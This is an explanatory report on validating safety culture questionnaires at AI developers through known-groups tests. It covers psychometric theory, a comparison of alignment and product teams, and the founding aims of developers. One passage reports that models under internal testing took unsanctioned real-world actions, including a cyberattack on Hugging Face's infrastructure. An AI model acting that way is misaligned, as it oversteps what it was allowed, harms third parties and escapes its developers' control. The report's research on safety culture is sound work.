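# Known-groups validation of safety culture measures for AI teams and developers

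## What a known-groups test is and why safety culture measures need one

A known-groups test checks a measure of something nobody can observe directly. An investigator picks two groups that should differ in that respect according to the best available theory, gives the measure to both, and checks whether their scores differ as predicted. For example, patients in treatment for depression should score higher on a depression questionnaire than their neighbours. Researchers could run the same check on measures of safety culture at AI developers, the companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time). They could compare teams within one developer, or compare whole developers.

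### Safety culture, safety climate and the instruments

Safety culture is an organisation's lasting shared values, assumptions and habits concerning safety. The term dates from the aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. As *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* recounts, the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed a poor safety culture at the plant and in Soviet society in its accident report. Safety climate is narrower and refers to staff's shared perceptions, at a given time, of how much priority safety really gets. That term comes from Zohar's 1980 study of Israeli manufacturing.

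*Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* reports more than 51 distinct definitions of safety culture and notes that many papers use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably. The distinction matters for measurement because questionnaires mostly capture climate. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, the paper behind a widely used hospital survey, calls the survey's scores "climate" because a survey can record perceptions but generally cannot measure behaviour, values or competence.

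In this field, an instrument is any fixed procedure that yields a culture score. Questionnaires are the most common kind. In *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017) pooled 1,504 items from 62 existing questionnaires and reduced them to 30, including "My supervisor places a strong emphasis on workplace safety" and "Safety issues are openly discussed between my supervisor and my workgroup". The home-care survey in *Adaptation and Psychometric Evaluation of a Patient Safety Culture Instrument* (Martins, Bucher Andary and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical negative item, on whether "staff are afraid to report their mistakes".

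Respondents answer each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer reverses the answers to negative items, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all the answers. Someone who answers 4 and 5 to the first two items and 2 to the third, which is negative, scores (4 + 5 + 4) / 3, or about 4.3. The team's score is the average of its members' scores.

The items deliberately ask about the supervisor and the workgroup. Beus and colleagues excluded statements such as "I regularly contribute to our safety efforts", which describe the respondent. *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach* also distinguishes the priority an organisation gives to safety from the priority an individual gives it. At an AI developer, these priorities could easily differ. A researcher may care intensely about safety and think that the employer does not, and a questionnaire that mixed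 the two kinds of item would count the researcher's own concern for safety as evidence of a good climate.

The second kind of instrument is the scored interview, in which an interviewer asks set questions and rates the answers by written rules. *Safety culture in the polish mining and extractive sector* describes expert interviews as a common method in its industry. Interviews can go much deeper than a tick-box form. *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?*, a study of a regulator's culture, used nine focus groups with 50 staff, averaging two and a half hours each. But that study was qualitative, and transcripts without scoring rules give no number to compare between groups.

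The third kind of measure is behavioural indicators, which record what an organisation does, such as near-miss reports or the time it takes to fix a known hazard. *Development of a New Index to Assessing the Safety Culture* used an audit-based approach of this kind because some researchers think questionnaires fail to reveal what a culture is really like. Outsiders who study AI developers usually have to rely on published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for "speak-up culture", largely because the company's safety framework promises whistleblower protections. That score reflects what xAI published and is weak evidence of what happens to an employee who complains.

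All three kinds need validating. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, whether it comes from a questionnaire or an observer's rating, and whether it describes a person or an institution. The same standards of evidence apply to all of these.

### Why nobody can simply check the scores against catastrophes

The obvious way to check a factory safety questionnaire is to see whether low-scoring groups have more accidents. Beus and colleagues compared workgroups' scores with the safety incidents that an organisation had recorded before and after the survey, and found that less favourable climates went with more incidents in both periods. Such evidence is hard to produce, and even industrial researchers seldom do so. In *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings*, da Silva, Bornia and colleagues (2026) reviewed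 27 studies and found that only a small proportion reported any test against outcomes.

The AI outcome that worries people most is a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of an advanced system. No developer has had one, so every developer's count is zero. The correlation between culture scores and catastrophes is therefore undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the counts, which is also zero. A single catastrophe wouldn't help much, because the data would come only after the harm and would add just one data point from a handful of companies.

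Smaller incidents can be counted. Fortune (2026) reported that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Counts of such incidents are useful as partial evidence, but they depend on what a developer notices and chooses to disclose. A developer with a good safety culture may well notice and disclose more, so a low count could mean either that few incidents occurred or that the developer missed or withheld some.

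Messick wrote that when small samples, contaminated criteria or restricted score ranges rule out a study comparing scores with outcomes, validation has to rely more on other evidence.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the standard account of that other evidence in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They wrote about tests of attributes, such as anxiety, for which no single outcome counts as the right answer. They called such an attribute a construct, meaning something unobservable that investigators postulate and expect test performance to reflect. Construct validation means checking whether the scores behave as they should if the test measures that construct.

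Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is an imaginary test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Construct validity becomes a question once someone proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more findings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its average falls step by step across four diagnosed groups, from patients with anxiety states down to those with psychopathic personality. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. No single result would settle what X measures, but together they leave few plausible alternatives to anxiety.

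Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the web of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs. A network for safety climate at an AI developer might start from the conjecture that staff come to believe safety has priority when they see managers delay a launch over a failed safety evaluation, and that staff who believe this raise more concerns. If this is right, safety climate scores should rise after such a delay, correlate with the number of concerns staff raise, and differ between teams whose managers treat deadlines differently. A known-groups test checks the last of these predictions, which is about differences between groups.

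### The church scale of 1929

The known-groups method predates the theory. Thurstone and Chave's *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929) presented a scale of attitude toward the church. Judges had sorted statements of opinion into eleven piles, from extreme approval to extreme disapproval, which gave each statement a scale value. Respondents ticked the statements they agreed with, and their score was the average value of those statements. Low scores meant a favourable attitude.

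Thurstone and Chave gave the scale to students and some faculty at the University of Chicago and to members of the Chicago Forum. Divinity students clustered at the favourable end, and the Forum had the most hostile average. The title page also asked respondents whether they attended church frequently and whether they were active members. Frequent attenders had a very different average from the rest. Respondents who answered yes to either question had odds of nearly ten to one of scoring in the favourable half of the scale.

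The ten-to-one figure describes only the people who said yes, and it would be much less impressive if most students scored in the favourable half anyway. The gap between the two groups' averages is better evidence. The design also has a weakness, because each respondent supplied both the group label and the score on the same form, so someone who wanted to look devout could slant both.

Thurstone and Chave said their results contained no surprises but showed that the scale "does not give absurd results" where one can make a reasonable prediction. If the scale works on groups whose attitudes are known beforehand, they argued, it is a "fair inference" that one can use it with some assurance on groups whose attitudes are not known. They added that the comparison did not validate the scale's unit of measurement, because a bare list of statements in rank order might have separated the groups equally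 well. A modern culture survey has the same limitation, in that it may rank two teams correctly even if a half-point gap between their scores has no particular meaning.

### Two ways to fail

Cronbach and Meehl used the church scale as their example of group differences and drew two rules from it. The first is that finding no difference between the groups counts heavily against the test. If churchgoers and non-churchgoers had scored alike, that would have "seriously challenged" the scale, even though churchgoing is only a rough indicator of the attitude itself.

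The second rule is that too close a match between score and group is also a bad sign, because the two groups' scores ought to overlap. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an intelligence test. Its designers pick items partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect because it would be almost a measure of age.

The remarks that Thurstone and Chave collected from students show why scores from different groups overlap. One student went to church out of habit but claimed to know nothing about religion. Another wrote, "I seldom go to church but I pray every day." A scale that put every attender on one side and every absentee on the other would have been wrong about both students. At an AI developer, some product engineers will work under a manager who takes safety seriously, and some alignment researchers (people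 whose main work is making models behave as intended) will think that the leadership ignores them. If a questionnaire separated the two teams perfectly, the most likely explanation would be an item like "My team spends most of its time on safety research", which effectively asks what job the respondent does.

### The four parts of a test

A known-groups test has a theory that predicts a difference between groups, labels that sort people or organisations into those groups, scores from the instrument, and a comparison of the groups' scores. The last column of the table describes a proposed study, not a completed one.

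| Part | Church scale | Swiss home care | An AI developer (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | People who favour the church attend it more | Staff who do not mainly work with clients rate safety culture higher | Staff on an alignment team perceive a higher priority for safety than staff on a product team |
| Group labels | Respondents' answers about attendance and membership | Respondents' answers about their work | Team membership in company records |
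| Scores | Average value of the ticked statements | Average of answers on a five-point scale | Average of answers on a five-point scale |
| Comparison | Gap between averages | Gap between averages | Gap between averages, plus the overlap |

The theory behind a known-groups test has to be explicit, and the people who will use the scores have to share it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second that a test works and the first that it does not. Safety culture measures face this problem because more than 51 definitions of safety culture are in circulation. Someone who thinks safety at an AI developer means preventing catastrophe and someone who thinks it means reliable products may not agree on which team should score higher.

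The labels matter just as much. They have to carry some information about the construct that does not come from the scores, but they do not have to be perfect. A good instrument can eventually be trusted more than the rough labels that first supported it.

### What a pass and a failure show

In the home-care study in the table, Martins and colleagues surveyed 672 staff of two Swiss agencies. Based on an earlier study's result, they expected staff who did not mainly work with clients to rate safety culture higher. The averages were 3.98 and 3.92, with a p-value of 0.257, which means that if the groups did not really differ, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The prediction failed, although the paper's abstract lists the difference among its findings.

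The second contrast succeeded. Staff who would tell friends that the agency was a safe one for their families gave it higher safety culture scores. But the questionnaire itself contains the item "This organisation provides safe care/services to clients". The grouping question and the questionnaire therefore both measured, in part, whether staff thought the agency was safe, so the instrument could hardly have failed this test.

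Bayes's rule shows why the second result is worth so little. A pass multiplies the odds that the instrument measures safety climate by this ratio:

P(pass | it measures safety climate) / P(pass | it measures something else)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valid questionnaire would pass the test 90% of the time and one that really measured job satisfaction would pass 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the questionnaire is valid by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so a failure is much more informative, which fits Cronbach and Meehl's first rule. If the group labels were doubtful, even a valid questionnaire might pass only 65% of the time. A pass would then multiply the odds by about 1.1 and a failure by about 0.9, so the investigator would learn very little from either result.

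Passing a known-groups test justifies continuing to use and test the instrument. In Cronbach and Meehl's words, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". Even after a pass, the scores may also reflect something irrelevant, such as general morale or skill at guessing the approved answer, and the instrument may cover only a small part of safety culture. Investigators can address these problems by testing further predictions that differ as much as possible from one another, because a rival explanation that fits one result will seldom fit them all.

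A failed prediction has three possible causes, according to Cronbach and Meehl: the instrument does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study did not test the prediction properly. Suppose that an alignment team is expected to score higher than a product team on a safety climate questionnaire but scores lower. The questionnaire may not measure safety climate. The theory may be wrong, because people who look for safety problems all day may see more of them and judge their employer more harshly. Or the "alignment team" may have kept its old name but now mostly do product work. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

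This freedom is easy to abuse, because someone who likes an instrument can blame the theory every time the evidence is negative. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl require new data to support a revised theory or scoring method before anyone relies on it. They also say that a test's developer may take the risk of trying to repair it, but that everyone else should treat essentially negative evidence from a proper study as a "stop sign" until someone reconciles the test with the construct.

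### The gap at AI developers

Searches of preprints, the web and the news up to early December 2026 found no published known-groups test of a safety culture instrument at AI developers. A company may have run one privately.

Among related work, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has invited staff of six frontier developers to answer an anonymous survey on topics including barriers to speaking up. AIWI has promised a report but states that it does not compare or rank companies. Respondents need not name their employer, which is a sensible protection for people with something to lose, but some answers will therefore lack the label needed to compare developers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an agency's poll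 in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. The figure is alarming if right, but Mousicos describes no check on whether the question separates workplaces where people can speak up from those where they cannot.

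## Comparing alignment teams with product teams

The obvious groups to compare inside an AI developer are an alignment team and a product team, which builds and releases AI products. An investigator has to make a separate prediction for each topic the questionnaire covers, because it is reasonable to expect the alignment team to score higher on some questions, but there are good reasons to expect no difference, or even a lower score, on others.

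### Company climate and team climate

Teams at one developer can have different safety climates even though they work under the same executives and policies. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (2005), Zohar and Luria explain how this happens. Top management sets policies, but supervisors decide how to apply them, and written procedures rarely cover every situation. Workers infer what matters from what their supervisor does when safety conflicts with speed. If a supervisor tells workers to skip certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule, they will conclude that safety has a low priority in their group, even if the official policy puts it first.

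Zohar and Luria tested this model on 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants. Each worker filled in two 27-item questionnaires, which Zohar and Luria then cut to 16 items each. One was about top management and included items such as "Is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule". The other was about the worker's direct supervisor and included items such as "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". Over the next three months, observers made seven randomly timed checks on how safely each group worked, and an inspector audited each plant's handling of hazards.

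Scores for top management correlated .46 with the audits, and scores for supervisors correlated .38 with the observed behaviour. The two climate scores correlated .41 with each other, so a group's view of its supervisor was related to the company's climate but far from determined by it. Differences between work groups accounted for about 17% of the variation in workers' answers about supervisors. Company climate also predicted how safely groups worked, but this link disappeared once Zohar and Luria controlled for group climate. This suggests that top management affects behaviour mainly through supervisors.

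Of the groups whose climate differed from their company's by at least one standard deviation, 84.2% scored higher than the company. Zohar and Luria infer that top managers tolerate a supervisor who is stricter than company policy more readily than one who is laxer. If so, an alignment team could have a much better climate than the developer it belongs to. But the 84.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's averages, which were lower for supervisors (3.37) than for top management (3.69). Zohar and Luria may have rescaled the two scores before comparing them, but they don't mention doing so.

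The model probably applies more strongly to AI developers. In the factories, group climate followed company climate more closely where the work was routine, because detailed procedures leave supervisors less to decide. Research and software development are much less routine than most production work, so managers at AI developers should have more discretion and their teams should differ more. This extrapolation has an important limit, because everyone in the study was a production worker, whereas alignment and product teams also differ in the work they do and in who chooses to join them.

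### What to predict for each dimension

**Personal concern about AI risk** should be higher on alignment teams, because people who worry about advanced AI have a reason to apply to them. But the two groups' scores will overlap a lot. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the employees who asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. A survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

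Personal concern is separate from safety climate, and one can be high while the other is low. Jacob Coxon, who researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers well but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). This is only one departing employee's opinion.

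Concern is easily confused with climate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 50% for "risk culture" partly because the company plans to survey employees about their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". Such a survey would show what staff expect from AI but very little about whether they think xAI puts safety first.

**The priority of safety in one's own team** should also be higher on alignment teams. A product manager's main goal is usually to launch something, and safety checks can delay the launch. An alignment manager's goals conflict with safety less often. The items have to be about how the manager handles such conflicts, because an item about how much safety research the team does would only identify the respondent's job. "My manager would miss a deadline rather than skip a safety check" works for both teams, because alignment researchers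 have deadlines too, and one in a hurry might test a model's hacking abilities without properly cutting it off from the internet.

**The priority of safety in the company** is much harder to predict. Alignment researchers may know that a safety evaluation was cut short or that executives refused a request for more computing power, while a product engineer may know only the published policy. This would lower the alignment team's scores. But alignment researchers also see safety work that product engineers never hear about, which could raise them. A somewhat lower score seems more likely, but a higher one is plausible.

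**Willingness to report problems** should be split into reporting flaws in a model and reporting executives who ignore safety rules. Alignment staff should be more willing to report model flaws, since finding them is a large part of their job. When reporting an executive, both teams face the same career risks and depend on the same protections. xAI's framework, for example, promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation to employees generally. The best default prediction for this kind of reporting is therefore no difference between the teams, at least among people with similar levels of personal concern. Someone who thinks a rule protects humanity may accept more risk to report a breach of it.

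**Trust in management** here means believing that executives will act on a safety concern. Alignment staff bring more such concerns to executives, so they have more chances to be disappointed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's superalignment team before quitting in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of building shiny products. But an alignment team that usually gets what it asks for could trust executives more than anyone else. An investigator who doesn't know the team's history can't predict whether it will score higher or lower than a product team.

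### Why a total score has no clear direction

The main mistake is to average all of these answers into one score and predict that the alignment team's will be higher, because the mix of items can decide which team scores higher even when nobody's opinion changes. Take a questionnaire with 16 items, some about the respondent's own team and some about the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment staff average 4.4 for their own team and 3.0 for the company, while product staff average 3.8 and 3.6. If eight items cover each topic, both teams score 3.7. With twelve items about the team and four about the company, the alignment team scores higher, 4.05 to 3.75. With four about the team and twelve about the company, the product team scores higher, 3.65 to 3.35.

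Hospitals provide a real example of scales pointing in different directions. In *Patient Safety Climate*, Nelson, Stone and colleagues (2011) compared infection preventionists, who work to stop patients catching infections in hospital, with quality directors, who have a broader and more senior role. They paired one of each from the same California hospital, and both rated the same senior managers. Nelson and colleagues predicted that the infection preventionists would give lower ratings.

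On a general scale of senior managers' engagement with safety, infection preventionists averaged 21.4 out of 25 and quality directors 20.4, the reverse of the prediction. On a leadership scale whose items mentioned infections, the infection preventionists gave lower ratings on four of the five items, but the difference between their total (19.5) and the quality directors' (20.4) could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Nelson and colleagues suggest that the infection preventionists were more critical when the questions were about their own speciality. That would fit the worry about alignment teams, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results. The comparison was also flawed because the quality directors answered by telephone and the infection preventionists online, and people tend to give more positive answers by telephone.

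One of Zohar and Luria's items about top management, "Gives safety personnel the power they need to do their job", could cause the same problem at an AI developer. A product engineer would answer it about colleagues, while an alignment researcher might answer it about their own treatment, including every request that executives turned down. Nelson and colleagues found that both groups rated senior managers higher at hospitals where the infection department had its own budget. An alignment team with a guaranteed share of the developer's computing power might likewise rate senior managers higher than one that has to ask for it each time.

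The people closest to a problem do not always judge it most harshly. In the Norwegian surgical departments covered by *Patient safety in surgical environments*, ancillary staff gave the most negative answers, although they were the furthest from patients. Anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists were more positive than surgeons and operating theatre nurses, although all four groups work directly with patients.

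Harsh answers can also be a good sign. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters for AI, lists "curmudgeons and critics" among the recurring themes in research on safety cultures. A developer that hires critics and listens to them may get worse ratings from its alignment team than one whose critics have all left. A low score from an alignment team on company priority is therefore weak evidence against both the instrument and the company.

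### How rank changes the answers

An alignment team and a product team may score differently only because one has more senior people. *Stanford-VA Palo Alto Survey Examines Health Care Workers' Attitudes Toward Safety* (Singer, 2003) reports a 2001 survey of staff at 15 California hospitals, from senior managers to front-line workers. Nearly half responded, and 18% of their answers were "problematic", meaning they suggested the absence of a safety culture.

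Senior managers were almost always more optimistic than front-line workers. Front-line workers were almost twice as likely to believe that senior managers did not clearly understand the risks of patient care, and more than twice as likely to feel that nobody rewarded them for acting quickly on a serious mistake. The survey shows that people at the same hospital can give very different answers depending on their rank, though it can't determine who was right.

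*Differences in Hospital Managers', Unit Managers', and Health Care Workers' Perceptions* found that views of respiratory protection at 98 hospitals also differed significantly by rank.

Differences in seniority can create a gap between teams' survey results. Suppose that on every team, 10% of senior staff's answers and 20% of junior staff's answers are problematic. An alignment team in which half the people are senior would average 15%, and a product team in which a tenth are senior would average 19%. The alignment team looks better even though being on it makes no difference to anyone's answers. An investigator can avoid this by comparing staff of the same rank across teams.

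Senior employees may also be more concerned about AI. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true and the hospital pattern also holds, senior people will be more worried about AI and more positive about their company. Scores on the two scales would then rise together across the whole workforce, and someone could easily mistake this for evidence that worried people create a better climate.

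In the California survey, senior managers who were clinicians answered more like other clinicians than like senior managers who were not clinicians. The work people do therefore matters as well as their rank, and an investigator has to consider it separately.

### Selection, job or climate

If the alignment team still scores higher after controlling for rank, there are three possible explanations. People who join alignment teams may be inclined to see safety as a priority wherever they work. The work may also make safety seem like a priority, because people who research safety all day hear about it constantly. The third explanation, and the only one that reflects a difference in safety climate, is that the team's manager actually gives safety higher priority when it conflicts with something else.

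Two further comparisons can separate these explanations. An investigator could compare people on the two teams who do the same job, such as software engineers who maintain internal tools. The investigator could also follow people who keep the same job when they move from one team to the other. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation for the gap | People with the same job on both teams | People who move but keep the same job |
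|---|---|---|
| Who joins the team | Gap remains | Scores stay the same |
| What the job involves | Gap disappears | Scores stay the same |
| How the team treats safety | Gap remains | Scores move towards the new team's average |

Comparing people with the same job is the easier of the two because it needs only one survey, but that survey needs many people, since each job has to appear on both teams in reasonable numbers. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2018) studied department and job type together in *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, a survey of 4,753 staff at 54 hospitals. A frontier developer has far fewer alignment researchers than that, and many of them do work that has no equivalent on a product team.

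Following people who move requires at least two surveys, one before the move and one after. Suppose the alignment teams average 4.1 on questions about their managers and the product teams 3.5, a gap of 0.6. Engineers who move from product to alignment go from 3.5 to 4.0, while those who stay in product go from 3.5 to 3.6. The calculation is:

(4.0 − 3.5) − (3.6 − 3.5) = 0.4

Subtracting the change among those who stayed removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a new company policy. The remaining 0.4 can't come from a fixed personal tendency, because the same people gave both sets of answers. If they also kept the same job, the new team's climate is the most likely cause. Selection or differences between the jobs would then explain the other 0.2 of the gap.

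The weakness is that people choose when to move. An engineer who has just fallen out with a manager may rate that manager unusually low, transfer, and then rate the new one highly out of relief. Surveying people several times before and after they move would reveal such a dip. Following people who move from a team with a good climate to one with a worse climate would also help, since their scores should fall.

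Reorganisations avoid the problem of employees choosing when to change teams. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI transferred the seven employees on its mission alignment team to other teams, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. But this creates another problem, because employees may see the end of their team as evidence about the company's priorities. Seven people are also too few to establish much. The team's name is misleading for this comparison too, because its task was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not to make models behave as intended.

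Sources can disagree even about whether a team exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI told TNW that it had not. According to both accounts, senior staff in several areas now share the work. An investigator should therefore record what each person works on at the time of each survey, instead of relying on team names.

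Departures from the company can also seriously distort survey results. According to a commenter on *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, most people concerned about existential risk who left OpenAI did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. This is an informal impression, but if the three least satisfied members of an alignment team resign, the team's average score rises although nothing has improved. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for progress by keeping the leavers' earlier answers in the analysis and measuring change only among people who answered both surveys.

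The cleanest comparison may be between two product teams that have similar jobs and similar recruits but whose managers treat safety very differently. Company records might show that one manager delayed a launch because a safety check was unfinished, while the other launched without finishing it. If a climate questionnaire works, the team with the more careful manager should rate its manager higher. This comparison is also the closest to Zohar and Luria's factories, where the groups did broadly similar work under different supervisors.

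### Predictions fixed before the data

Investigators should publish their predictions before anyone answers the questionnaire. Otherwise they can treat almost any result as a success, because they can plausibly attribute a high score to the alignment team's good climate and a low score to the team noticing more problems.

The predictions should include some comparisons where no difference is expected. For example, alignment and product teams should score the same on access to an anonymous reporting channel that is open to all staff. If the questionnaire really measures general morale, the happier team will score higher on everything, including this. A questionnaire that measures separate things should show gaps on some scales and not on others. Predicting no difference requires deciding in advance how small a gap counts as none, because a small survey can easily miss a real difference.

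The table gives such predictions for a proposed study using five-point scales. All comparisons are between people of similar rank. The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.2 points are illustrative, and a real study should base them on a pilot survey.

| Dimension | Groups | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal concern about AI risk | Alignment and product | Alignment higher by at least 0.3 | Worried people are more likely to join; says nothing about climate |
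| Priority of safety in own team | Alignment and product | Alignment higher by at least 0.3 | Managers' goals conflict with safety less often |
| Priority of safety in own team | Two product teams, one with a manager who delayed a launch over a safety check | That manager's team higher by at least 0.3 | Same kind of work, different treatment of safety |
| Priority of safety in the company | Alignment and product | Probably lower for alignment; not counted as a pass or failure | Alignment staff see more gaps, but also more safety work |
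| Priority of safety in the company | Two product teams under the same executives | Within 0.2 | Both judge the same executives from similar jobs |
| Willingness to report a flaw in a model | Alignment and product | Alignment higher by at least 0.3 | Finding flaws is part of the job |
| Willingness to report an executive | Alignment and product staff with similar personal concern | Within 0.2 | Same protections and same risk to careers |
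| Access to an anonymous reporting channel | Alignment and product | Within 0.2 | The channel is open to all staff |
| Trust in management | Alignment and product | No direction; not counted as a pass or failure | Depends on how executives treated earlier requests |
| Total of all answers | Alignment and product | No prediction | The mix of items decides the result |

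## Comparing developers founded around safety with developers founded around speed

The same kind of test can compare whole developers. In theory, staff at a company founded to make AI safe should see their company as giving safety a higher priority than staff at a company founded to build AI quickly would. This comparison is hard to make because most founders mentioned safety or the good of humanity, and none of the six developers below named speed as its purpose.

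### What the founders said

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn money for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that a race to build artificial general intelligence would leave no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to succeeding first.

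Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and called it an AI safety and research company. When its shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had had "an obsession with safety and public benefit" from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. Its only goal and product was to be a safe superintelligence. But the founders also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so someone searching founding statements for signs of speed would find one in SSI's.

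DeepMind's founders wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. That is not a safety purpose, although they asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its laboratories, so an investigator also has to decide which founding to use when classifying the developer.

Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk argued that a maximally curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. xAI's launch announcement listed Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser.

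Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI research laboratory in 2013 to advance the field through open research. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg combined the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Facebook's early motto, "Move fast and break things", is the closest that any of the six developers comes to a founding commitment to speed, but it was about software in general and predates the laboratory.

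Judged by their founding documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI belong in the safety group, DeepMind and xAI arguably do too, and the speed group is empty. "Founded around speed" describes a company's reputation. An investigator can at least check whether founders named safety as a main purpose, and could ask several people to classify the founding documents with the company names removed. On a strict reading, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta go in the group whose founders did not name safety as a main purpose.

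Disagreement about what "safety" means is a problem here too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current products. Someone who agrees with her has no reason to expect Anthropic's founding purpose to raise its score on a questionnaire about ordinary product safety.

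### Why founding purpose might last or fade

Founders choose the first employees, who then interview the next ones, so founders who care about safety may end up with a company full of people who do. Founders also set early habits, such as who has to approve a release, and write the legal documents that set out what directors should consider. There is some evidence from other companies that early choices last. In *Building the Iron Cage* (1999), Baron, Hannan and Burton studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley and found that founders' original ideas about managing employees helped predict how much management the companies had later, though amount of management is very different from safety climate.

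Growth works against all this. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it listed. Take an imaginary developer of that size whose first 100 employees have all stayed and average 4.6 on a climate questionnaire, while the 5,200 who came later average 3.8. The company's average is:

(100 × 4.6 + 5,200 × 3.8) / 5,300 ≈ 3.82

The first 100 people raise the score by less than 0.02. Founding purpose can substantially affect a large developer's score only if it also changed whom the company hired later or how managers behave now.

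Turnover can move a founding culture to a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did Sutskever. If people who join for safety reasons are the most likely to leave when they feel ignored, OpenAI's founding purpose may predict the culture of the companies its former staff started better than it predicts OpenAI's culture today.

Money is another pressure. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought the new wealth could change Anthropic's internal culture. These are informed guesses, and nobody has published a before-and-after survey that would test them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*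 that Anthropic told prospective investors its position on safety could bring "political backlash". A company preparing to list has to disclose such risks, so the warning is only weak evidence that Anthropic will keep its position despite a backlash.

### The end of unilateral pause commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need before it built or released more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

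Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, though it did not lower the safeguards it already had. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the old commitment was weaker than it looked because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards for future models and could relax them if its rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from looser ones and will tighten them if its rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

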